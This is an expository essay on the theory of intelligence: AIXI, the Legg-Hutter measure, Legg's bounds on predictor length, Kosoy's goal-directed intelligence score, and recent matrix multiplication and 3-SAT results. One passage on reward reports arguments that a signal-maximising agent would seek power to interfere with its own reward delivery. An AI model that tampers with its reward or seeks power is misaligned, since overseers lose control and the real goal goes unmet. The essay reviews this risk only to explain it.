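Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, and $E$ is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward can't exceed 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the environment's description length. The measure is meant to capture a general ability to achieve goals, without reference to humans, particular senses or what the agent is made of. AIXI has the highest possible score because it maximises this sum.

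Simple environments count for far more toward an agent's score than complicated ones. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe chess, then perfect chess adds at most $2^{-1000}$ to the score, while an environment with a ten-bit description can add up to 1/1024. Deep Blue therefore scores very low. Legg and Hutter place it below a crude learner that keeps a table of the average reward after each pair of observation and action, picks the action with the highest average nine times in ten, and otherwise acts at random. A learner whose table covers the last two steps scores higher, because it can discover, for example, that alternating between two actions earns more reward. Legg and Hutter were unsure how well people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, so some learning algorithms might beat us.

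Nobody can calculate the score, because $K$ is uncomputable. Legg and Hutter accept this and argue that people should first define a concept as cleanly as possible and then look for practical tests that approximate it.

### Whether AIXI counts as a simple theory

AIXI is also uncomputable. Hutter designed a limited version, AIXI*tl*, which outperforms every other agent whose program has at most $l$ bits and takes at most $t$ steps per cycle. But it needs on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. Even at $l = 300$, too few bits to store 40 letters of ordinary text, $2^l$ is about $10^{90}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Hutter could remove this factor only by adding an even larger fixed number of steps. Demski, who finds AIXI's precise version of Occam's razor fruitful, thought that AIXI*tl* was the wrong way to make the idea practical.

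For this reason, Ngo's 2018 essay did not count AIXI as a simple theory of intelligence. Ngo called it a brute-force approach and compared it to using physics to describe biology. A fox obeys the laws of physics, but a biologist who knows only those laws can't explain its fur. The formula for AIXI covers the tasks of every possible mind, but it doesn't show how a mind with limited time could do any of them.

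Hutter used almost the same comparison to recommend AIXI. Quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of light and electrons, is in principle a complete theory of chemical processes, and Hutter thought AIXI similarly reduces the problems of AI to questions of computation. So Ngo and Hutter largely agree about what AIXI is but disagree about how much remains to be explained once someone has defined the goal. Kosoy replied to Ngo that physics is not enough for biology, but that chemistry could hardly have reached its modern level without quantum mechanics.

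Her reply shows that a fundamental theory can be useful, but comparing AIXI to quantum mechanics is not yet justified. Physicists could check quantum mechanics against the hydrogen atom long before anyone applied it to large molecules. The nearest equivalent Hutter could report in 2009 was a simplified relative of AIXI that played two-player games in which each player chooses between two moves, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

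### The choice of reference computer

AIXI's formula also contains a reference machine, $U$, which someone has to choose. The choice hardly matters for description length or for Solomonoff's predictions, because a different machine changes the lengths and the number of mistakes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee.

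Leike and Hutter proved this by constructing what they call a dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, even a foolish one, they define a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. They then choose a reference machine on which this world has a very short program, so AIXI initially assigns it a probability of about 99%. AIXI spreads the other 1% over all computable environments in the usual way.

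With rewards scaled between 0 and 1, an AIXI that departs from the policy can expect at most about 0.01, because it assigns 99% probability to the punishing world, where it would get nothing. If it obeys, it gets the same rewards in both worlds, so it will obey as long as it expects the policy to average more than 0.01. An obedient agent would also observe the same things in both worlds, so the 99% never changes. If the policy guesses only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will score one third, while someone who tosses a coin will score one half on average.

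The predictor in the four-program example could not get stuck like this, because it saw the next bit whatever it had guessed, whereas an agent sees only the results of its own actions. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, but may never find out what rewards another policy would have produced.

The bad machine can be fairly similar to the ordinary one. Leike and Hutter calculate that a machine with the 99% prior needs only about seven extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary machine. Translating programs in the other direction also takes few extra bits if the policy is simple.

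The intelligence measure depends on the machine in the same way. Any computable policy, including "do nothing", can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine. An AIXI built for one machine can score close to the minimum on another. Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has this property, because some computable environment gives that policy high reward and its rivals low reward. They concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory", dependent on the choice of machine.

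A sceptic can use this result against the claim that AIXI is short. If an agent's life has a fixed length, then for any policy there is a machine on which AIXI would follow it. "Act as AIXI would" therefore rules out no policy until someone specifies the machine, and the machine's description can be arbitrarily long. One can reply that nobody would choose a machine with a punishing world built into it. That is reasonable in practice, but no one has found a principled way to separate natural machines from unnatural ones. Hutter had called this the most important open problem in the area, and probably the hardest. Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, but showed that no stable set of weights exists.

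Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that methods such as Thompson sampling reduce the problem. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its weight and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter described an exploring agent whose average performance approaches the best possible on any reference machine. But it has to try actions it expects will lose it a lot of reward, and it can also meet that standard by falling into a trap where nothing it does matters any more.

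Some dependence on a prior may even be desirable. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Google's driving software would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving, but it starts with knowledge about roads.

### Simplicity and the interpreter

*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) takes Leike and Hutter's result further and questions whether simplicity should be part of a theory of intelligence. A program is short or long only relative to something that interprets it, such as a programming language or a physical machine. Bennett calls this interpreter an abstraction layer and represents it as a vocabulary. If a vocabulary had a separate word for every possible fact about the world, any behaviour could be described in one word, so all behaviours would be equally simple. Differences in complexity appear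 only when the vocabulary is limited.

Yet simple hypotheses do tend to predict well. Bennett argues that this is because people, and other goal-directed processes, give short names to ideas that apply widely. In Bennett's view, the wide application produces the good predictions, and the short name is a side effect. A learner should look for what Bennett calls weakness. If two rules fit all the examples so far, but one allows a thousand possible further cases and the other only ten, the learner should choose the first, even if it is longer. In Bennett's experiments, learners that chose weak rules generalised 110 to 500% better than learners that chose simple ones.

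The point about interpreters is correct, and it generalizes the dependence on $U$. The argument for weakness is less secure, because Bennett's proof assumes that all tasks in a given vocabulary are equally likely. That assumption is also a prior, and someone has to choose the vocabulary. Even if Bennett is right, the result would count against Occam's razor more than against short theories, because "choose the weakest rule that fits" is as brief as "choose the simplest".

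### Kosoy's list of gaps

Kosoy describes AIXI as the starting point of her research programme, which she sets out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). She matches each part of her definition of an agent to a piece of mathematics. Bayesian probability covers building models of the world, Solomonoff's prior covers making them sophisticated, and maximising expected utility covers planning, which together give AIXI. She then lists five problems:

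- AIXI ignores limits on computation.
- It does best on average over possible worlds, but has no guarantee of doing well in the actual one.
- It can value only what it observes.
- It treats itself as standing outside the world.
- It describes an ideal agent, and gives little help in recognising real agents or working out what they want.

The second gap is partly a problem of deciding what performance guarantee to require. No agent can be guaranteed to do well in every environment, because some first moves are irreversible and the agent can't know in advance which ones. Even without such traps, a world with a short description can take very long to learn. Kosoy's example is a terminal that gives a reward only after the agent types a secret password. A 20-bit password adds only about 20 bits to the description of the world, but it has about a million possible values, so the agent would need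 around half a million attempts on average.

The third gap concerns reward, which AIXI receives as part of its observations. Many people want fewer people to suffer from malaria, and a false report that the disease had disappeared would not satisfy them. An agent that maximises an incoming signal has no reason to prefer the real disappearance to the false report if both produce the same signal. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) review arguments that such an agent would have an incentive to gain power so that it could interfere with how its reward is delivered.

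In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI, which is outside its world, to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating them. AIXI is defined on the assumption that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. And because AIXI is uncomputable while all its hypotheses are computable, none of them can describe a world that contains AIXI itself or another agent like it.

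Kosoy adds that this position distorts Occam's razor. Physicists look for simple equations about particles and fields, whereas AIXI looks for short programs that print its own observations. This is like writing physics as a theory of the colours at each point on someone's retina.

The Legg-Hutter measure does not close the fifth gap, because it depends on the reference machine and takes the reward as given. For a real animal or network, someone first has to work out what it is trying to achieve. We can always say that a system wanted to do exactly what it did, but by that standard everything is perfectly rational. Kosoy has proposed a different measure of goal-directed intelligence to avoid this problem.

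### Attempts to repair the theory

In 2015 researchers at MIRI found a way to include the agent among its own hypotheses. They added a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same device. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent and perhaps underrated approach. It also makes the agent easier to approximate than AIXI, because an ordinary program can produce answers that get closer to the oracle's the longer it runs. But the agent still has no limit on its computation. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds that there are many reflective oracles, and the solution works only if all the agents use the same one, as though someone had designed them together.

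Wyeth and Hutter studied a more direct change, which they call joint AIXI. It treats the agent's actions and observations as a single sequence and applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole, so the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Consider a world that copies each action back as the reward. Solomonoff's method can fail to learn this simple rule if an adversary chooses the actions. The actions may have no computable pattern, in which case no single program in the mixture fits the whole sequence, even though the rewards only copy the actions. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to one lets the predictor learn every deterministic environment. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the uncorrected agent would ever choose actions that cause this failure.

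Kosoy's own approach, infra-Bayesianism, lets a hypothesis describe one part of the world and leave the rest open. Such a hypothesis can specify that the reward copies the action without predicting the actions. It is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case. The approach is meant to help an agent that is too small to contain a full model of its world. A further development, infra-Bayesian physicalism, replaces hypotheses about the agent's observations with hypotheses about the physical universe and the computations that run in it. In 2023 Kosoy wrote that most of the work still lay ahead.

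*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* has since extended AIXI to several agents that are part of the world they reason about, and lets each consider environments that contain other universal agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the AIXI framework today's best understanding of machine intelligence in the limit, but acknowledges that it has not been the main source of progress in AI. It also suggests that training a large network to predict text from the internet can be seen as a limited approximation of Solomonoff's method that improves as the network grows. To follow AIXI's recipe, engineers would then add search and planning.

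So far the repaired theories have stayed short. Joint AIXI changes one probability distribution in the original definition, and the reflective version adds one device. Infra-Bayesianism needs much more mathematics, but it can still be set out in papers, while a full description of a brain would take billions of bits. However, no single version closes all five of Kosoy's gaps, and combining the repairs may not be enough. The largest gap is computation. Even if the best program for a limited machine is long, a short theory could still explain how long it has to be and why.

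## Why a capable program may have to be long

AIXI and Solomonoff induction, the prediction half of AIXI, can have short definitions partly because no machine ever has to run them. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no computable predictor is both nearly as general and nearly as short as Solomonoff induction. If a computable predictor can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity, its own program must be about that complex.

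Legg puts few limits on the predictor. It can be any program that reads a finite string of bits, always halts, and outputs one bit as its guess at the next bit. It has unlimited time, memory and data. It learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes, so that from some point on every guess is right, even if nobody knows when that point has come.

Under these rules, some very short predictors learn very complex sequences. Suppose a sequence starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros forever. A program that always guesses 0 will learn it. But this example doesn't show that a few thousand bits of code could learn every sequence that a program of up to a million bits can generate.

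### The sequence that does the opposite

Take a predictor that guesses whichever bit has come up more often so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. We can build a sequence against it by asking for each guess and writing down the other bit:

| Bits so far | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 (tie) | 1 |

The sequence is 101010…, which is easy to continue, yet the predictor gets every bit wrong. A better predictor might start with two guesses of 0 and then repeat the bit from two places back. It makes only one mistake on 101010…, but it gets every bit wrong on 110011001100…, where each bit is the opposite of its guess.

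Every computable predictor $p$ has an opposite sequence, which we can call $\omega$, and $\omega$ is about as simple as $p$. To print it, a program needs a copy of $p$ and a loop that runs $p$ on the bits so far, flips the answer and prints the result. The loop has the same length, $c$ bits, whatever the predictor is. So

$$K(\omega) \le K(p) + c$$

Now suppose that $p$ learns every sequence with a complexity of at most $n$. It does not learn $\omega$, so the complexity of $\omega$ must be greater than $n$. This gives

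$$n < K(\omega) \le K(p) + c, \quad\text{and therefore}\quad K(p) > n - c$$

If the loop takes 100 bits, a predictor that learns every sequence generated by a program of up to a million bits must itself be more than 999,900 bits long.

Letting the predictor toss coins doesn't help. The loop can estimate which bit the predictor is less likely to guess and print that one, so the predictor will do little or no better than chance. Legg also applies the result to agents that act, because they have to predict the rewards of their actions.

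### A predictor that is barely long enough

A predictor need not be much longer than this. Legg describes one with about $n + 2\log_2 n$ bits that learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$. It simulates all programs of up to $n$ bits and follows one that has matched the data so far. But some programs stop printing after a while, and no general method can tell which ones will, so a predictor that waits for all of them to continue may wait forever.

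Legg's solution is to build into the predictor the number $h$ of programs of up to $n$ bits that print forever. After seeing $k$ bits, the predictor runs all programs of up to $n$ bits in parallel until $h$ of them have printed $k+1$ bits. It then looks among these $h$ for programs whose first $k$ bits match the data, and predicts the next bit of the first match in a fixed order. Programs that later stop printing can cause mistakes early on. But eventually only the $h$ endless programs print enough bits to be included, and one of them prints the true sequence.

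There are fewer than $2^{n+1}$ programs of up to $n$ bits, so $h$ fits into $n+1$ bits, plus about $2\log_2(n+1)$ to mark where the number ends. For $n = 1{,}000$ this comes to about 1,021 bits. The rest of the predictor is fixed code, so when $n$ is large, $h$ takes up nearly all of the predictor's length. No program can calculate $h$ from $n$ in general. If one could, the predictor could use it in place of the stored number, and would then be shorter than Legg's lower bound allows. The predictor can't learn $h$ by watching the sequence either, whereas the million coin tosses that a coin-game player might store all came from experience.

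A predictor may have to be long even to learn a single sequence. Legg shows that for every $n$ there is a sequence, with a program of about $n$ bits, that no predictor shorter than $n$ bits can learn. To build it, Legg starts with a predictor that copies whichever of the shorter predictors has made the fewest mistakes so far, then makes each bit of the sequence the opposite of what this predictor predicts. The predictor being copied is wrong at each step, so all the short predictors go on making mistakes forever.

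### What nobody can prove

The lower bound also limits what mathematicians can prove about prediction. If a consistent set of axioms and proof rules can express statements about predictors, then for large $n$ it contains no proof that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$, even though such predictors exist.

To see why, suppose there were such a proof for $n = 1{,}000{,}000$. A short program could go through all possible proofs in order until it found one about some predictor $p$ and this value of $n$, then print $p$. The program would have to contain the axioms, the search loop and $n$, which takes about 30 bits. If the axioms and the loop take 900 bits, the whole program is about 930 bits long. But $p$ has no description shorter than 999,900 bits, so a program this short can't print it.

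The argument resembles Gregory Chaitin's proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which states that any consistent system of this kind leaves some true statements unproved. Legg estimated that, for reasonable choices of axioms and reference machine, the limit sets in when $n$ is around 1,000. He concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

Anyone can list all the possible versions of Legg's predictor, one for each value that $h$ could have, and prove that at least one of them works, but for large $n$ nobody can prove which one. The theorem about length is itself short, although it covers every computable predictor. Legg denies only that there is an elegant *constructive* theory, one that could also be used to build a predictor. A short theorem about programs that have to be long is what we would expect if the general theory is simple and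 particular agents are complex.

### Paying in time instead of length

The theorem would count heavily against the simple-algorithm picture if a capable mind had to learn every sequence up to some high complexity. But Legg showed that the sequences that need long predictors take extremely long to compute. One short predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the $n$-th bit within $2^n$ steps, at least from some point on.

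This predictor tries candidate programs in order. After seeing $n$ bits, it runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps. It discards those that disagree with the data or haven't produced the next bit in time, and follows the first one left. If that program predicts the next bit wrongly, the predictor discards it for good once it sees the correct bit. Only finitely many programs come before the true one, so the mistakes must end. Researchers call this strategy identification by enumeration, and it goes back to E. Mark Gold's work in the 1960s on how a learner could identify a language from examples.

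The predictor does not need $h$, because it can stop each program at the time limit. A short program can still compute its opposite sequence, but that program has to run the predictor, which takes longer than the limit allows. After 100 bits, the predictor has to run about $2^{101}$ programs for $2^{101}$ steps each, or about $6 \times 10^{60}$ steps in total. No design can avoid long running times altogether, because if a predictor ran well within the limit, its opposite sequence could also be computed within the limit, and the predictor would have to learn a sequence that it always gets wrong.

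We can make the enumeration much faster by starting with very short programs. Suppose the $n$-th bit of each sequence takes at most $n^2$ steps, and the predictor tries only programs of up to $\log_2 n$ bits. There are about $2n$ of these, so a prediction takes roughly $2n^3$ steps, which is feasible for moderate $n$. This predictor is short and fairly fast, and it still learns every sequence in the class eventually. But it is useless in practice, because it won't try a 1,000-bit program until it has read $2^{1000}$ bits of data.

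Legg acknowledged that learning "in the limit" becomes trivial once the sequences have a time bound. He suggested also limiting the predictor's resources and asking how quickly it learns, but warned that this makes the analysis much harder. Real agents face this harder problem. The atmosphere takes one day to produce tomorrow's weather, so a forecast has to be ready sooner than that. A forecaster with far less computing power than the atmosphere can't run thousands of candidate simulations that each take more than a day. Building something useful into the forecaster's program saves both time and data. Legg's theorem doesn't determine how much an agent needs to have built in, which depends on the environments it will face.

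The flipping argument also applies to measures of complexity that include running time, because flipping a bit takes almost no computation. On such a measure, a very powerful predictor must have high complexity, but the program can be either long or slow.

### Kosoy's score for goal-directed policies

Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence uses a combined cost of this kind. The cost $C$ of a policy includes the length of its program and terms for the time and memory needed to prepare and run it. Preparing a policy corresponds to training a neural network. Time enters as a logarithm. If each bit of length and each doubling of time adds one unit to $C$, a program that searches through all 20-bit passwords therefore has about the same $C$ as one with the password written into it.

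A policy $\pi$ has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$ if there are a prior $\zeta$ and a utility function $U$ such that every policy $\pi'$ that does at least as well as $\pi$ has a cost of

$$C(\pi') \ge D_{KL}(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta) + C(U) + g$$

"At least as well" means at least as much expected utility, according to $\zeta$ and $U$. The term $D_{KL}(\zeta_0 \| \zeta)$, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is a penalty for the prior's departure from a default prior $\zeta_0$ that gives more weight to simple worlds. The score is therefore the complexity of the simplest program that does at least as well, minus the complexity of the beliefs and goals involved.

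Suppose the goal of a game takes 2,000 bits to describe and the prior takes another 1,000. If no program shorter than 10,000 bits can match a certain player, that player scores at least 7,000. In the fair-coin game, by contrast, the player who always guesses one head is also perfect but scores about zero, because one line of code is enough to match it.

The definition deals with the trick of claiming that a system wanted to do exactly what it did. A utility function that rewards only the actions of $\pi$ has to contain a description of $\pi$, so $C(U)$ is about as large as $C(\pi)$ and the score is close to zero. The same happens with a prior that assigns high probability to terrible punishment for any other behaviour. A participant in the discussion objected that such a contrived utility function takes only slightly longer to describe than the policy. Kosoy answered that for an intelligent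 policy this difference has to be very negative, meaning that the goal must have a much shorter description than the behaviour that achieves it.

A policy copied from a million coin tosses has a very long program but would almost certainly score close to zero, because a shorter program could achieve any simple goal that the tosses achieve. Kosoy thinks one can prove that computable random processes rarely produce high scores.

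If the measure counts only description length, a policy $\pi$ can score high only if its program is long, because $\pi$ is itself one of the policies that do as well as $\pi$. A score of a million requires a program of at least a million bits, and only uncomputable policies can have an infinite score. When running time also counts, a program can be shorter if it runs for longer. A different reference machine changes the length-only score by at most a constant, but can move AIXI from the top of the Legg-Hutter scale almost to the bottom.

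So there is a one-line definition of intelligence under which highly intelligent policies are complex. That follows from the definition and is not evidence that useful abilities are complex. If somebody discovered a program with a complexity of 3,100 that played the game above perfectly, every player's score in that game would fall to about 100 at most. To find out whether good solutions to real problems are long, we have to look at particular algorithms.

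### Faster ways to multiply matrices

In the 2018 discussion, a commenter gave matrix multiplication as an example of a problem where better algorithms are more complicated. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The method taught in school multiplies two $n \times n$ matrices with $n^3$ multiplications and fits in a few lines of code. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two $2 \times 2$ matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A programmer can cut a large matrix into four blocks, cut each block into four again, and make the same saving at every level. For matrices with 1,024 rows there are ten levels, so the number of multiplications falls from $8^{10}$, about 1.07 billion, to $7^{10}$, about 282 million. In general, the number of multiplications grows as $n^{\log_2 7}$, or about $n^{2.81}$.

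Strassen's method for multiplying matrices takes more code than the school method, and later algorithms with exponents of about 2.37 were far more complicated than either. The commenter concluded that algorithms generally don't get simpler as they get better. Solving a problem in reasonable time may require exploiting many regularities, only some of which it shares with other problems. Human intelligence could then be a long list of algorithms for the regularities in our environment, with no simple core.

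Kosoy replied that mathematicians could understand matrix multiplication whether or not its best algorithms are simple. There may be a lowest possible exponent, with a fairly simple algorithm that gets as close to it as we like and a proof that no algorithm does better. Or the algorithms may get longer without limit as their exponents fall, and finding a program with a given exponent may be intractable or even uncomputable. In that case she expected an understandable proof of this. Either way there would be a theory of how performance depends on program length and computing power, which is what she expects for intelligence. She added that if good algorithms for intelligence are long and take a lot of resources to find, AI would probably take much longer to build, because evolution used enormous resources in its search.

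For several more years the records fitted the commenter's pattern. By 2025, researchers had lowered the exponent to 2.371339 by refining an approach called the laser method. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered it to 2.371177 by combining machine learning with AlphaEvolve, an AI system that improves computer programs. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered it by another 0.000018. By this stage each improvement came from solving a large numerical optimisation problem.

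In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof, found by one of its models, that lowered the exponent to 2.25 by starting from the multiplication of polynomials. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) describes the argument as 13 pages long and non-constructive, meaning that it proves suitable algorithms exist without producing one. Mathematicians soon found explicit algorithms. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives one with an elementary, self-contained proof, and a program can reach the bound by applying a fixed identity recursively. Shpilka (2026) also gives one in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) extends the result from complex numbers to every field, a number system that allows division.

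The commenter's rule held from 3 to 2.37 and then failed, because the largest improvement in decades used a more elementary argument than the small improvements just before it.

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a 111-page preprint with a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that a computer has checked part of it. If the whole proof holds, the usual conjecture that the exponent is 2, which Kosoy had mentioned, is false. But the more convenient of her two possibilities would be close to true, because there would be an explicit algorithm that reaches the lowest exponent and a proof that no algorithm can do better. She had imagined a proof simple enough for human mathematicians to find and understand, whereas an AI found this one and people will need some time to understand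 it.

The new algorithms don't help anyone multiply actual matrices. OpenAI's 13-page paper offers "no competitive finite matrix size", and Kosoy had pointed out that the school method is good enough for most purposes. Practical programs get much of their speed from code tuned to particular chips.

### The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026

Another famous problem gave way in the same month. 3-SAT asks whether we can choose "true" or "false" for each of $n$ variables so as to satisfy a list of conditions, each about three variables, such as "$a$ is true or $b$ is false or $c$ is true". There are $2^n$ combinations to try. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which states that for some fixed $c > 0$ every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps. In October 2026 OpenAI and another AI company, Anthropic, both refuted it. Lance Fortnow, writing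 on the blog Computational Complexity, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The exponent still grows with $n$, but more slowly than any fixed multiple of $n$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input, after producing 14 million tokens (words or parts of words).

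*Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT $\neq$ W[1]* (2026) explains that a separate algorithm for each value of $c$ would have been enough to refute the hypothesis, even without a general procedure for producing them. Such a collection would have resembled Kosoy's endless series of longer programs, but in fact a single algorithm covers every value of $c$.

The main idea is also short. Majdoddin (2026) explains in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that Anthropic's method turns the conditions into a network of $K$ nodes, each linked to every other. Each link carries a string of bits, and each node holds a table of numbers. The number of solutions is then one enormous sum over all possible strings. A single rule rewrites part of this calculation as terms that are added and subtracted, each of which takes little computation when done in its own order. The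 algorithm then merges groups of nodes and applies the same rule to the merged network.

Each level of this recursion squares the number of nodes and multiplies the cost exponent, measured per bit on the links, by a constant factor, which is $1/\sqrt{2}$ in the version that gives the best bound. Two levels therefore halve the exponent. If we start with 10 nodes, we need $10^4$ nodes to halve the exponent, $10^{16}$ to divide it by four, and $10^{64}$ to divide it by eight.

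Other people soon found simpler proofs. Fortnow mentions two, by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, that appeared within days and aimed for simplicity over speed. By late November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary, self-contained proof in 18 pages. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reproduces a statement from their paper that they used ChatGPT extensively. The algorithm has a short description, even though it was not found until 27 years after the hypothesis was proposed.

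It is also useless for any formula that could physically exist. For formulas with as many conditions as variables, Majdoddin calculates that the proved bound for Anthropic's algorithm beats the best older methods only above about $2^{33858}$ conditions. Several improvements lower this to about $2^{420}$, which is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, around $2^{266}$. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate after improvements is $2^{8.6 \times 10^9}$ variables. Szeider shows in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the faster of OpenAI's two versions tries every combination unless the formula has at least $2^{131071}$ variables or conditions.

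Majdoddin also proves that better constants can't close this gap. No algorithm with the same grid-like recursion can gain on general 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ variables, because its exponent falls too slowly as the network grows. The proof is a small example of the kind of theory Kosoy wants, since it predicts the performance of a family of algorithms, including ones nobody has written.

### What growth rates leave out

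Exponents and growth rates can make short programs look better than they are. In the 1970s Leonid Levin described a short program, now called Levin search, for any problem whose answers are easy to check. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives each program of length $l$ about $2^{-l}$ of the time, and checks their outputs. If some 1,000-bit program solves the problem, Levin search also solves it, in about $2^{1000}$ times as many steps plus the time for checking. That factor doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so it doesn't affect the growth rate.

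Matrix products are easy to check, because a few random tests costing about $n^2$ steps each will almost certainly expose a wrong answer. So even if algorithms had kept getting longer as their exponents fell, one short program could have matched all those exponents. A matrix multiplication program never has to be long to achieve a good growth rate, but a longer program can avoid the short one's enormous fixed factor, which matters on a real machine. This weakens the commenter's example, which is about exponents, but not the underlying idea that a program may need many specialised methods to finish in reasonable time.

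The 3-SAT result gives that idea some support. Fortnow points out that the new algorithm doesn't help with Subset Sum, which asks whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a target, or with the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest round trip. The best methods for these still take roughly $2^{n/2}$ and $2^n$ steps. We can translate both problems into 3-SAT, but the translation adds so many variables that the gain disappears. A much faster 3-SAT algorithm would get around this, but Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, consider it plausible that none exists, and that 3-SAT can't be solved in $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. For now, an agent that had to solve all three problems would need a separate method for each.

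## Hardware: the best program depends on the machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), made the machine part of the definition of a good agent. They started from perfect rationality, which requires the policy with the highest expected utility over an environment class $\mathbf{E}$:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{\pi} V(\pi, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $V(\pi, \mathbf{E})$ is the policy's average utility over the environments in the class, weighted by how likely each one is. The formula leaves out the machine that has to run the policy, and usually no machine can compute the winning policy's actions in time. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would find the right move, but it might take $10^{50}$ times longer than a tournament allows.

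Bounded optimality asks for the best program instead of the best policy:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

$\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ is the expected utility of what the machine does when it runs program $l$, including any delays. If the machine's memory is finite, at least one program in $\mathcal{L}_M$ maximizes $V$.

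The formula is one line long for every machine, but its solution can be enormous. Russell and Subramanian imagine a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory that plays tournament chess. The memory holds about 67 million bits, so it can store any one of $2^{67{,}108{,}864}$ programs. At least one of them has the best expected score against human grandmasters, but nobody knows which. A computer with twice the memory can store any one of far more programs, and the best one is probably different.

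A long program can still have a short description in Kolmogorov's sense. Suppose the agent has a fixed lifetime, and a computer can simulate the machine and every environment in the class. A short program can then go through everything the machine could run, calculate the expected utility of each candidate, and print the best one. It needs only descriptions of the machine, the environment class and the utility function $U$, so

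$$K(l_{\text{opt}}) \le K(M) + K(\mathbf{E}) + K(U) + c$$

where $c$ covers the search loop, ignoring the few bits that mark where each description ends. Three of Kosoy's four sources of complexity appear on the right-hand side. Her fourth, design flaws, accounts for the difference between the best program and the one an agent really has. Hardware can therefore add no more complexity to the best program than it takes to describe the hardware.

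In practice nobody could run this search, even for the chess computer, so an agent that has to act soon must store its program in a form it can use directly, which may fill its whole memory. Legg's long predictors are complex even when computing time is unlimited. The search can't find them because no finite calculation shows which sequences a predictor will eventually learn.

### Three procedures and a deadline

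Russell and Subramanian illustrate the definition with an agent that must act before a deadline, which is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The agent has three procedures for choosing an action, called quick, medium and careful here. A procedure's quality is the average reward from the action it recommends. A procedure that hasn't finished by the deadline earns nothing.

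| Procedure | Quality | Running time | Value | Time at double speed | Value at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 2 s | 0.16 | 1 s | 0.18 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 5 s | 0.25 | 2.5 s | 0.375 |
| Careful | 0.7 | 7 s | 0.21 | 3.5 s | 0.455 |

The medium procedure finishes in time in half of all cases, so it is worth $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The careful procedure recommends better actions but finishes in time in only 30% of cases, so it is worth 0.21. On a machine twice as fast, with the same task and goal, the careful procedure finishes in 65% of cases and becomes the best choice.

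The agent can also run several procedures in turn and use the best result it has when the deadline comes. With these numbers, running medium and then careful ties for best on both machines. On the slow machine the careful procedure never finishes, so the sequence earns the medium procedure's 0.25. On the fast one it earns $0.35 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.455$. But this tie depends on the exact numbers. If the medium procedure's quality were 0.45, no sequence would be best on both machines, because the slow machine would do best with quick followed by medium, worth 0.235, and the fast machine would still do best with careful alone.

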